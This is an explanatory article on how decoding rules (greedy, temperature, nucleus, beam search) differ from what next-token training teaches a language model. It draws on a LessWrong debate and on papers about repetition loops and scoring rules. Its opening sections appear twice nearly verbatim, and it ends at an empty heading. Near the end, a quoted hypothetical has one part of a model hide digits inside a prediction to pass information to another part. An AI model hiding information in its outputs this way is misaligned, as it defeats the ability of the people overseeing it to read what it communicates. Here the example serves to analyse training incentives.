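# Sampling from a language model versus the tendencies its training gives it

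## What is the difference between what a model samples and what training taught it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A separate procedure, called the decoding rule, uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot generates all its text by repeating this process.

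The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. So a chatbot's sentence has at least two causes, the training that set the weights and the decoding rule that picked the tokens, and people often confuse them. For example, some people doubt that language models can plan because "it always picks the likeliest next word", which is a claim about the decoding rule and is false for many systems. Others doubt it because "its training only ever scored the next word", which is a claim about training. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these claims for an answer to the other.

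### A disagreement over the word "greedily"

In 2024, Oliver Habryka and dxu debated on the discussion forum LessWrong whether a system trained to predict the next token can pursue an outcome many tokens away. Their debate appears in *Goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*. (A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to one set of next-token probabilities.) Habryka, the sceptic, called current models "1-token reasoners". He contrasted them with an imagined 100-token reasoner, whose first 99 tokens would each be right in their own place and would also help make the 100th right.

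His partner dxu was not convinced that the one-token form of the task settles much. The right next token often depends on text far back in the input, and the process that wrote the text may have been looking ahead. dxu gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games. In one forward pass, its network gives probabilities for only the next move. But it learned those probabilities by imitating the results of a search through later positions, so dxu expected its internal computation to look ahead to some extent.

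Habryka still held that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, "greedily think about the very next token", even when that token spoils the task. He said a transformer "will give you the highest probability next token" and won't output a less probable one that would make the later tokens easier to get right.

A commenter objected that this depends on how one samples. Habryka is right if the decoding rule always takes the most probable token. But if it draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it, then by the chain rule of probability, the result is a non-greedy sample from the model's learned distribution over whole texts.

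Habryka accepted the mathematics and said he had instead meant "the inductive biases on the model". He said training gives a model no incentive to output tokens that are predictably improbable but make future tokens easier to predict. He had two cases in mind. A model partway through a proof might restate what it has established before those facts drop out of its context window, the stretch of text it can take as input. Or a model faced with a sum too long for one forward pass might write a token only to get more steps of computation, and then get the next several digits right.

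Both men of this exchange, if the commenter was one, had a point, and the two points do not conflict.

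## What is the difference between what a model samples and what training taught it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses those probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot produces all of its text by repeating these steps.

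The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. So a chatbot's sentence has at least two causes, the training that set the weights and the decoding rule that picked the tokens, and people often confuse them. "It always picks the most likely next word" is a claim about the decoding rule, and is false for many systems, while "Its training only ever scored the next word" is about training. People use both claims to question whether language models can plan, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

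### A disagreement over the word "greedily"

In the 2024 LessWrong discussion *Goal oriented cognition in a single forward pass*, Oliver Habryka and dxu debated whether a system trained to predict the next token can pursue an outcome many tokens away. (A forward pass is one run of the network, from the text so far to one set of next-token probabilities.) Habryka, who was sceptical, called current models "1-token reasoners". He contrasted them with an imagined 100-token reasoner, whose first 99 tokens would each be right in their own place and would also help make the 100th right.

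His partner dxu doubted that the one-token form of the task settles much, because the right next token often depends on text far back in the input, and the process that wrote the text may have involved looking ahead. dxu gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games. In one forward pass, its network gives probabilities only for the next move. But it learned them by imitating the results of a search through later positions, so dxu would expect its internal computation to involve some looking ahead too.

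Habryka maintained that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, "greedily think about the very next token", even when that token spoils the task. He wrote that a transformer "will give you the highest probability next token" instead of a less probable one that would make the later tokens easier to get right.

A commenter objected that this depends on how one samples. If the decoding rule always picks the most probable token, Habryka is right. If it draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it, then by the chain rule of probability the whole text is a non-greedy sample from the model's learned distribution over texts.

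Habryka accepted the mathematics but said he had meant "the inductive biases on the model". He argued that training gives a model no incentive to output tokens that are predictably improbable but make future tokens easier to predict. In one of his examples, a model partway through a proof might restate known facts before they drop out of its context window, the stretch of text it can take as input. In the other, a model doing a sum too long for one forward pass might write a token only to gain more steps of computation, and then get the next several digits right.

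Both had a point, and the points do not conflict. The same remarks appear in another LessWrong thread, *The idea that ChatGPT is simply predicting the next word is...*, where one commenter describes OpenAI's GPT-3 as "trained to be myopic" and another brings up the chain rule.

### From weights to text

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens that follow it. A model with weights $\theta$ supplies $P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$, the probability of one token given everything before it. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, note, that is all a next-token predictor supplies directly. The probability of a whole continuation comes from multiplying:

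$$P_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

This product is the learned distribution. It exists once the weights are fixed, even if nobody samples from the model.

Generating text from the learned distribution is a separate step from training. According to Columbia University's lecture notes *Lec 10*, the choice of method depends on the kind of text one wants and the errors one suspects in the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Plain sampling, also called ancestral sampling, draws each token with the probability the model gives it. The slides of Stanford University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* present generation this way, as computing the next-token probabilities and then sampling from them. Other rules change the probabilities before drawing. A temperature setting $T$ raises each probability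 to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so values below 1 favour the likely tokens further. Truncation removes the unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. Plain sampling is the case with $T = 1$ and no truncation.

In an invented example, a model reads a maths problem and gives probability 0.6 to a token that starts the calculation and 0.1 to a token that starts a restatement of the problem, with the remaining 0.3 spread over other openings. With the same weights, greedy decoding never restates this problem, while plain sampling restates it about one time in ten. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, also without changing the weights, raises the odds of calculating over restating from 6 to 1 to 36 to 1.

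The text a rule extracts from a distribution can differ from the distribution much more than that. Another commenter on the dialogue gave figures for davinci-002, an OpenAI model, continuing "Once upon a time, there was a" for 32 tokens. A normal continuation about a little girl with a special gift had a total log-probability of −35.3. The word "a" repeated 32 times had about −23.5, making it roughly 130,000 times as probable. A rule that picked the single most probable text would return the nonsense every time. Plain sampling hardly ever produces it, because ordinary stories are so numerous. With the commenter's illustrative numbers, ten thousand repetitive continuations averaging $10^{-10}$ each add up to one chance in a million, while some $10^{16}$ ordinary ones at $10^{-16}$ each take up nearly all the rest.

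The commenter raised this example against Habryka's idea of training a model on several tokens jointly. Habryka replied that human text would still be the standard of correctness, so a row of "a"s would be wrong, and the commenter admitted to misreading the proposal. The example is still a good illustration of what decoding can do to a fixed distribution.

### Training on true text and training on the model's own text

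Training starts from random weights and changes them to lower a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually computed from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a training text. The program takes the negative logarithm of each probability, so tokens the model considered less likely add more to the loss. A token with probability 0.6 adds 0.51, and one with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. The program then shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the total.

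Under teacher forcing, the standard method for learning from a body of text, the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, never from its own output. Suppose a solution in the training text restates the problem where the model put most of its probability on calculating. That prediction incurs a high loss, but the next one still starts from the restatement in the text. This method needs no decoding rule because it doesn't involve choosing tokens.

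Bachmann and Nagarajan object that "next-token prediction" refers to both teacher-forced training and the loop that generates text afterwards, which they argue can fail in very different ways. An early mistake in the loop becomes part of the input for everything after it, which doesn't happen in teacher-forced training.

Habryka relied on the same fact. He wrote that during training the model predicts all the tokens in parallel, with the true text as prefix, so no learning signal can pass through the effect of a predicted token on the tokens after it. His original text made a different argument, about how much of the earlier computation a transformer can still reach from later positions, but he removed it after a commenter corrected him. The commenter explained that the learning signal from a later token does run back into the computation at earlier positions, regardless of distance. Teacher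 forcing therefore lets later tokens shape what the network computes at earlier positions, but it blocks any learning signal through the choice of an earlier token.

On-policy training can reward a model for restating a problem when doing so leads to more correct answers. The model samples its own text, which is then scored, for example by checking the final answer or predicting how a human would rate it. The common form is reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of the choices that led to high scores. Habryka excluded this kind of training from his claim, and guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to keep repeating the problem to itself. Chatbot developers generally add such training after the teacher-forced stage, so his claim is about models before that training.

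### Four kinds of claim

The exchange on LessWrong mixed up claims about four things. All four kinds of claim can be made about a model restating a problem before solving it.

| Kind of claim | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule | The procedure that turns probabilities into tokens | "Greedy decoding never lets this model restate the problem; plain sampling does so one time in ten." |
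| Learned distribution | One trained model with fixed weights | "This model gives a probability of 0.1 to answers that open with a restatement." |
| Training incentive | The objective and the data | "Teacher-forced training gives a restatement no extra credit for making the solution easier." |
| Inductive bias | The learner's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well | "Where the training texts leave open whether to restate a new kind of problem, this learner tends to end up restating it." |

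The example sentences are logically independent. A model may restate problems only because the people who wrote its training texts did so, and not because restating helps. It may also give restating a high probability but never do it, if the decoding rule always picks the most probable token and another token is slightly more probable.

The term "inductive bias" causes confusion. Strictly, it refers only to a learner's preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well. For example, if three points lie on a straight line, many wavy curves also pass through them. A learner that returns the line has a bias towards it, because the points alone do not favour the line over the curves. For language models, the training data may leave open how the model treats texts unlike any in training. They may also leave open how the network works internally, since two models can assign the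 same probability to every text but compute those probabilities differently.

Habryka's claim, by contrast, is mostly about which predictions get a lower loss. His explanation of what he meant by inductive biases relies on the word "incentivized", and earlier in the dialogue he wrote that training "does not actually incentivize performance on long-chained reasoning". If that is true, it is true for a learner with any inductive bias.

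Inductive bias in the strict sense matters when we go from "training gives no credit for this" to "the model will not do this". A model can pick up a habit without getting credit for its usefulness. It may learn the habit by imitation, or carry it over from texts where it was common to problems where it happens to help. On imitation, dxu asked what a model would learn from text written by a superintelligence, and argued that imitating such text at all well would almost certainly require something like search inside a single forward pass. Habryka agreed, and added that the model would be dangerous long before its imitation was any good.

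### What is left of Habryka's claim

Habryka's wording is wrong as a description of what a language model outputs. In the invented maths example, plain sampling picks the restating token one time in ten, although another token is six times as probable. If the restatement makes the calculation easier, the model has done exactly what he wrote that it won't do. Under greedy decoding, the sentence about the highest-probability token becomes true, but only because of the decoding rule, so it would be true of any model, whatever its training.

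Habryka's intended claim still holds, because plain sampling happens after training and doesn't change the weights. It reproduces the learned distribution without adding anything that training failed to put there. Suppose people restate their problems one time in ten in the training text. A perfect imitator would also restate one time in ten, even if it would solve far more problems by restating every time. Habryka gave a more extreme example, arguing that if repeating the problem every few thousand tokens were extremely helpful but never occurred in the training text, the model would not do it. Elsewhere he wrote that a system trained on imitation "will never" repeat the problem to keep it in view, then corrected himself in the same sentence to say that it will do so only as far as humans have to.

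The corrected version is worth keeping. A teacher-forced model can produce helpful but improbable tokens at roughly the rate people do, but its training gives no credit for how those tokens help the model's own later predictions. The reply about sampling doesn't address what "greedily *think*" could mean for the computation inside the network. Habryka acknowledged a "decent chance" that he was totally wrong about models predicting one token at a time.

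### Two random draws

Habryka told the commenter that they were talking about different probability distributions, but he did not say what the other one was. A good candidate is the distribution over models that training could produce. Plain sampling draws a text from one trained model, but that model is itself the result of a random draw, since training usually starts from random weights and takes the training texts in random order. Repeating the training with another random seed would produce a somewhat different model, with its own learned distribution.

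Suppose someone gives one model the same maths problem a thousand times, and 100 of the answers restate the problem. The model's rate of restating is then about 10%, give or take a percentage point or two. A second training run might have produced a model that restates the problem 4% of the time, and a third run one that does so 15% of the time. Another million answers from the original model would make the estimate for that model more precise, but they wouldn't show how much the rate varies between training runs.

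The commenter's reply was about randomness in which text a model produces. A claim about inductive bias is about which model training produces, so a thousand answers from one model count as a single observation as evidence for such a claim. Greedy decoding removes the randomness in the text but doesn't affect the randomness in which model training produces. One can work out the training incentive from the objective and the data, without sampling texts or models.

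## Does choosing one token at a time make the output short-sighted?

Choosing tokens one at a time does not by itself make a text short-sighted. If a program draws each token with the probability the model gives it, it produces each whole text with exactly the probability that text has in the learned distribution. Greedy decoding, low temperatures and truncation do make the output short-sighted, in a sense that a small example can make precise. Decoding rules that compare whole texts can add foresight that the weights lack.

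### Plain sampling and the chain rule

For example, a model might write texts of two tokens, where the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The second is x (0.55) or y (0.45) after A, and z (0.9) or w (0.1) after B. Multiplying the two tokens' probabilities gives the learned distribution over the four possible texts: Ax 0.33, Ay 0.27, Bz 0.36 and Bw 0.04.

One way to draw a text at these rates is to fill a box with 100 tickets, 33 of them marked Ax, 27 Ay, 36 Bz and 4 Bw, and pull one out. Plain sampling instead draws one token at a time, first A or B, and then a second token from the probabilities that go with the first. A comes up 60% of the time, and x follows it in 55% of those cases, so Ax comes up 33% of the time, as it does with the tickets. The other three texts also come up at the same rates as with the tickets.

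The general proof is hardly longer. Let $Q(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x)$ be the probability that plain sampling produces the text $y_1, \dots, y_n$ after the prompt $x$. The chain rule of probability holds for any random process that produces tokens in order, so

$$Q(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} Q(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each factor on the right equals the model's probability $P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$ by the definition of plain sampling. The product of these probabilities is the learned distribution, so $Q = P_\theta$. The same proof covers texts of different lengths if the end-of-text marker counts as a token.

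Drawing the first token without looking ahead still gives each full text its correct probability, because the model's 0.4 for B is already the total for every text that begins with B, 0.36 plus 0.04. The first draw chooses between two groups of texts according to their total probabilities, and the second chooses a text within that group.

The chain-rule proof doesn't depend on the model's weights. It holds even for an untrained model with random weights, where plain sampling produces each nonsense sequence with exactly the probability the model gives it. If people write Bz nine times in ten but the model gives it a probability of 0.36, plain sampling produces it 36% of the time. So the proof can't show whether training put any foresight into the distribution.

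### Greedy decoding and temperature

Greedy decoding picks A, which has probability 0.6, over B, which has 0.4. It then picks x, because 0.55 is more than 0.45, so it writes Ax every time. But the most likely text is Bz, with probability 0.36 against 0.33 for Ax. Greedy decoding misses Bz because it picks the most likely token at each step instead of maximising the product of the probabilities. When it chooses between A and B, it doesn't take into account that z has a probability of 0.9 after B.

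The loss is small here, but it can be larger. If A led to a hundred equally likely tokens instead of two, greedy decoding would still choose A first and produce a text with probability 0.006, while the probability of Bz would remain 0.36.

Lowering the temperature is a milder version of the same thing. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to add up to 1. One could also square the probabilities of the four whole texts and rescale once. The two procedures give different distributions:

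| Text | Plain sampling | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.5, each token | Temperature 0.5, whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.33 | 1 | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Ay | 0.27 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.233 |
| Bz | 0.36 | 0 | 0.304 | 0.414 |
| Bw | 0.04 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Sharpening each token makes Bz rarer than it was under plain sampling, even though Bz is the likeliest text and a low temperature is meant to favour likely text. This happens because the program rescales the squared probabilities at each step by dividing them by their sum. After A, the squares of 0.55 and 0.45 add up to 0.505, and after B, the squares of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 0.82. Dividing by the smaller sum gives texts that start with A a bigger boost, and that sum is smaller because the model is less sure how those texts continue. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead preserves their ranking, because all four are divided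 by the same number, 0.313.

The effect shows up in the first token too. Plain sampling starts with B 40% of the time. Per-token sharpening cuts this to 31%, while whole-text sharpening raises it to 42%, because B leads to the most probable text, Bz. As the temperature approaches zero, the per-token version turns into greedy decoding and always writes Ax, while the whole-text version always writes Bz. Whole-text sharpening therefore has a kind of look-ahead, which will matter for some results on reasoning. It is also much harder to do, since the divisor is a sum over every possible text. Setting a chatbot's temperature applies the per-token version.

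### Truncation

Two truncation rules are widely used. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, so the number it keeps varies from step to step. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020) because a fixed k is too large where only one or two words make sense and too small where hundreds do.

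With a threshold of 0.85, the only change in the example is that the nucleus rule drops w after B, because z alone reaches 0.9. Bw becomes impossible, and the probability of Bz rises from 0.36 to 0.40. With a threshold of 0.6, A alone is enough at the first step, so the rule drops B. The program then writes Ax 55% of the time and Ay 45% of the time, and it can never write Bz, the most likely text.

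Truncation also has the rescaling problem. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) illustrates it with the prompt "The cat sat on" and top-k sampling with k set to 2. The model gives the continuation "a fence" a probability of 0.01, and the four continuations that survive truncation add up to 0.26. Rescaling whole texts would give "a fence" 0.01/0.26, or about 0.04. Rescaling at each step gives it 0.125, about three times as much. The two surviving words after "a" have a combined probability of only a fifth, so the program multiplies each word's probability by five.

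Kempton and Burrell found this distortion to be large for top-k and temperature sampling and much smaller for nucleus sampling. They argue that it fully explains why top-k gives a worse trade-off between quality and diversity than nucleus sampling. If so, top-k does worse because of how it divides probability among the tokens it keeps, and the usual explanation, that it keeps the wrong tokens, is mistaken.

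Plain sampling has none of these distortions, but Holtzman and colleagues had a practical reason to truncate. They gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with under a billion weights, the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With plain sampling, the model continued the story with cattle that speak a "huge, beautiful, paradisiacal Bolivian linguistic thing". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. If bad tokens made up only 1% of the probability at each step, 87% of 200-token texts would contain at least one. Each bad token also becomes part of the input for everything after it.

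In their measurements, GPT-2 gave lower probabilities to its own plain samples than to text written by people. If GPT-2 had learned the human distribution perfectly, its samples would have had the same probabilities as human text on average. The chain-rule proof shows that plain sampling adds no error of its own, so the gap must come from the learned distribution.

Hewitt, in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, attributes the tail of unlikely words to the training loss. The loss on a token grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so training favors leaving a little probability on almost every word. This is useful when the model scores text but harmful when it generates text. On this account, truncation is meant to remove that added probability and recover an underlying distribution that the model never outputs directly.

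Nucleus sampling is a crude way to remove unlikely tokens. When a document opens with "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" more than 95% of the probability, so nucleus sampling at 0.95 removes every other token, including "was" and the comma. After "Donald", it leaves only "Trump". Hewitt proposes a rule that keeps any token above a small fixed probability, and lowers that threshold further when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Human raters found long documents generated with this rule more plausible than those from nucleus sampling, though they preferred the real documents to both.

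### Why the likeliest text can be a strange one

Beam search is the standard way to look for the most probable text, which greedy decoding can miss. It keeps several partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and keeps only the few most probable results. With a width of two partial texts, it would keep both A and B in the example, compare all four texts at the second step, and return Bz.

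The most likely text is often nothing like the texts a distribution usually produces. This can happen even with a perfect model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, but it almost certainly won't occur, because there are more than $10^{28}$ sequences with 60 heads and 40 tails.

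The story opening from the comments on the dialogue between Habryka and dxu shows the same phenomenon in a language model. The row of 32 "a"s was more probable than the ordinary story, yet plain sampling almost never produces such a row. By the commenter's figures, the first "a" had a log-probability of −9.32, or about one chance in 11,000, and the second had about one in 2,400. The probability was 22% for the third and had reached 95% by the end of the row. The first two tokens therefore account for nearly three quarters of the row's total log-probability. A thorough enough search would find this text, but greedy decoding would not, because it would never choose the first "a".

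In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used exact search on translation models to find, with certainty, the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. A text's probability can only fall as it gets longer, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one it had found. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 30.3 for beam search with a width of ten, 29.3 for greedy decoding, and 2.1 for exact search.

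An empty translation can be the most probable output even if the model would rarely produce it by sampling. If a good translation has 30 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00002. If the model gives ending at once a probability of 0.0001, the empty translation is more probable than the good one, but plain sampling would return it only about once in ten thousand tries. The 51.8% is therefore the share of sentences whose most probable translation is empty, not the probability that the model gives to an empty translation.

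Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as a fault in the model, and the coin example does little to excuse that fault. All heads is a legitimate outcome of the coin, but no translator answers a sentence with nothing, so a perfect model would give an empty translation almost no probability. Their attempts to repair the search support their view. When they banned very short outputs, the most probable translations clustered at the next shortest lengths. When they divided each log-probability by the text's length, exact search produced translations of about the right length but still scored slightly below ordinary beam search. Beam search failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of sentences, and they concluded that translation systems of the time relied on these failures to produce usable output.

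In open-ended writing, Holtzman and colleagues found that beam search made GPT-2 repeat itself. With a beam width of 32, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university in its continuation of the unicorn story. At a width of 64 or more, it stopped right after the prompt.

### What makes models repeat themselves

These are old models, but repetition has returned in reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave several of them problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. All of them looped at low temperatures and looped less at higher ones.

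Greedy decoding is one cause of looping, but Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in the learned distribution are also a key cause. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the answers of a larger one, looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned the larger model's distribution perfectly, the two would have looped equally often.

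They propose a mechanism that works much like the A/B example. At some point in a problem, a teacher might take the correct next step with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding from the teacher's distribution would always move forward. If the correct step is one of five that the student can't tell apart, the student does best in training by spreading the 0.7 evenly among them. Each step then gets 0.14 while going back keeps its 0.3, so greedy decoding from the student's distribution goes back every time.

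Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial path-finding task built this way. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. These are corrected figures, from models they retrained after someone found a bug in the synthetic experiments. A higher temperature stopped the loops but did not correct the model's probabilities. In a version of the task where the training examples also included wrong turns, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 in length, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

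Much smaller errors can also cause loops. In another version, the right answer was to choose among five branches at random, and the trained model gave each a probability of around 0.2. But the branch that was slightly ahead on one visit tended to be ahead on the next. Greedy decoding therefore made the same choice again and again, and success fell to 44%, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures Pipis and colleagues tried. They call the tendency to favour the same branch across visits an inductive bias, which is a looser use of the term than a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well, since here the data favour an even split.

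Once a loop has begun, it tends to strengthen. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase like "I don't know" rises with each repetition, as it did for the row of "a"s. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes a dispute over the cause of this feedback, in which one camp blames repetition in the training text and another blames copying circuits in the trained network. Researchers in the first camp trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive text and found that its output was more repetitive when the training text was.

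Vera Zúñiga's own evidence comes from comparing 17 existing models. The test feeds a model two random tokens, adds its most probable next token, drops the oldest and continues, to check whether the model ends up repeating one token forever. Pythia-160M did so from 43% of starting points and GPT-Neo-125M from 5%, although the two are similar in size and learned from the same collection of text. Size and training text together therefore don't determine how often this happens. The test is narrow, because the model gets only two tokens of context at a time, and nine tokens of ordinary context change the result a great deal. As Vera Zúñiga acknowledges, a comparison like this can't overturn an experiment that changed the training data.

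The decoding rule's effect is easier to measure, because one can change the rule without changing the weights. Chen and Wang (2026) use the chain rule to do this in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. As long as a loop continues, its text is known, so the probability that it continues for another hundred rounds is the product of the probabilities of each repeated token. Under plain sampling, every factor is below 1, so there is always some chance of escape. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, a repeated token whose probability reaches 0.9 becomes the only one that can be sampled. If this happens at every position in the loop, escape is impossible.

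Chen and Wang fed eleven open models sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. With the nucleus threshold at 0.9, there was no chance of sampling a token that would break the repetition during the last ten repeats for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model. Plain sampling always left some chance of breaking it.

A way out in theory may be of little use in practice, as their test with free-running text shows. They asked for lists, tables and other structured output, 360 times for each setting, and counted the outputs that were still looping when they reached the limit of 3,000 tokens:

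| Decoding rule | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' recommended settings (temperature 0.6 with truncation) | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Plain sampling | 24 | 0 |

Llama's loops disappeared with plain sampling, which draws from the learned distribution without modifying it, so in that sense the decoding rule caused all of them. Qwen still produced 24 outputs that looped to the end with plain sampling, so those loops come from the learned distribution, not from greedy or truncated decoding. Plain sampling also had a drawback for Llama, which delivered at least 90% of the requested items in 23% of cases, compared with 53% with the recommended settings.

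Another remedy is to penalise repetition directly, but this also has a drawback. Chen and Wang tested DRY, a popular rule that lowers a token's probability if it would continue a repeat of an earlier passage. DRY cut accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations often have to reuse the same expressions.

### Foresight that comes from the decoder

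A decoding rule can also make a system look more far-sighted than its training would suggest. In a toy example, each remark in a conversation is a letter from A to K. Someone opens with a letter from A to J. In the training data, the reply repeats that letter 90% of the time and is K the other 10%. If the reply is K, every later remark is also K. Otherwise, each later remark is a random letter from A to J. A model learns these probabilities perfectly through ordinary next-token training, and a program then uses the model to write the rest of the conversation.

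K is probably the wrong prediction for the first reply, but choosing it makes all the later predictions certain. Greedy decoding never chooses K, while plain sampling chooses it 10% of the time, because that is how often it occurs in the data.

Beam search with a width of two always chooses the sequence of Ks. After the first reply, it keeps the repeated letter, with probability 0.9, and K, with probability 0.1. After the second, the repeated letter has split into ten continuations with probability 0.09 each, while K followed by K still has 0.1 and is now the most probable sequence. By the fifth reply, the sequence of Ks still has 0.1 and each alternative has 0.00009.

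The beam search code compares the two futures, outside the model. The model gives K a probability of 0.1 as the first reply because one reply in ten was K, and it would do the same if K made the rest of the conversation harder to predict. The example therefore does not contradict Habryka's argument that training does not encourage a model to sacrifice accuracy at the start to make its later task easier, although the output alone might suggest that the system had done so.

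This sort of foresight aims only at probable text. K wins because it is monotonous, which is also why a row of "a"s scores higher than a story and an empty page scores higher than a translation. Looking ahead towards something more useful requires a different score for the finished text, as chess programs have in the outcome of the game. In the 2024 dialogue, dxu pointed out that AlphaZero's network learned from searches that stopped after 800 positions, yet its play keeps improving when it searches further during a game. The weights are the same, so the additional foresight comes from the search.

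For a language model, the simplest equivalent is to draw many answers and keep those that pass a check. Suppose the model that restates one maths problem in ten is right 80% of the time when it restates the problem and 40% of the time when it doesn't. About 18% of the answers that pass will then contain a restatement, up from 10% before the check, with no change to the weights.

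## Does next-token training reward a token for helping later ones?

Teacher-forced training doesn't reward a model for a token that makes later tokens easier to get right, although the losses on later tokens do shape the computation at earlier positions. Even without that reward, the loss determines how often the best possible model would write such a token.

### The loss and its lowest point

The usual loss is the cross-entropy. For a prompt $x$ and a continuation $y_1, \dots, y_n$, both drawn from the training texts $D$, it is

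$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Everything to the right of the bar comes from the training text. To see where the loss is lowest, take a single context, such as one particular maths problem. Let $p(v)$ be the share of training texts in which token $v$ comes next, and $q(v)$ the probability the model gives it. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

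$$-\sum_v p(v) \log q(v) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v) + \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the writers' choices, which the model can't change. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Because $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$, the divergence with its sign reversed, $\sum_v p(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$, is at most $\sum_v q(v) - \sum_v p(v)$, which is zero. The divergence is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are the same, so the loss in this context is lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies.

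Each context's weight in the total loss also depends only on the training text. A model that can set its probabilities separately in every context therefore minimizes the total loss by matching the training text's next-token frequencies in each one. By the chain rule, its distribution over whole texts then matches that of the training text.

Statisticians call a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probabilities. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that the logarithmic score is strictly proper and that it is the language-model loss with the sign reversed. This property depends on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event, which *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*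 (2025) traces back to at least 1956. Teacher forcing satisfies this assumption because the writers finished their texts before training began.

### What restating a problem would cost

Suppose that 1% of writers restate a certain maths problem before answering it. Answers are right 90% of the time after a restatement and 50% of the time without one. A model has learned these frequencies exactly. What happens if someone raises its probability of restating from 0.01 to 0.5 and changes nothing else?

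The average loss at the first token rises from $-0.01 \log 0.01 - 0.99 \log 0.99$, or 0.056 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), to 0.693 nats. The loss at the answer doesn't change, because the program still includes a restatement in 1% of the training texts.

| Probability of restating | Loss at the first token | Loss at the answer | Right answers in the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
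| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.689 | 50.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.689 | 70% |

Training does not use the last column. When the model writes its own text by plain sampling, it is right with probability 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.504 before the change and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 after it. A user would much prefer the second model, even though its training loss is 0.637 nats worse. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) calls what the user cares about the end-to-end loss, which counts only whether the final token is right after the model has generated all the steps itself.

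So the model with the lowest training loss restates as often as writers do after the same preceding text, no matter how much restating more often would help it. If writers restate 30% of the time in texts that open as worked solutions for students, this model does too, and a user can take advantage of this by writing a prompt that opens the same way.

The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes next-token training as "consequence-blind" and warns that people often confuse predicting text accurately with steering it towards something easy to predict. A commenter gives an example in which steering would be very useful. One part of a model predicts the 10th Fibonacci number, and another part, too weak to work out Fibonacci numbers alone, predicts the 11th. The first part could write 55.0000000000034 instead of 55, hiding the 9th number, 34, in the decimals. The second part would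 then only need to add 55 and 34 to get 89. But in training the second part receives the plain 55 from the text, so the hidden digits make the first prediction wrong without helping the second.

### Predictions that change what they predict

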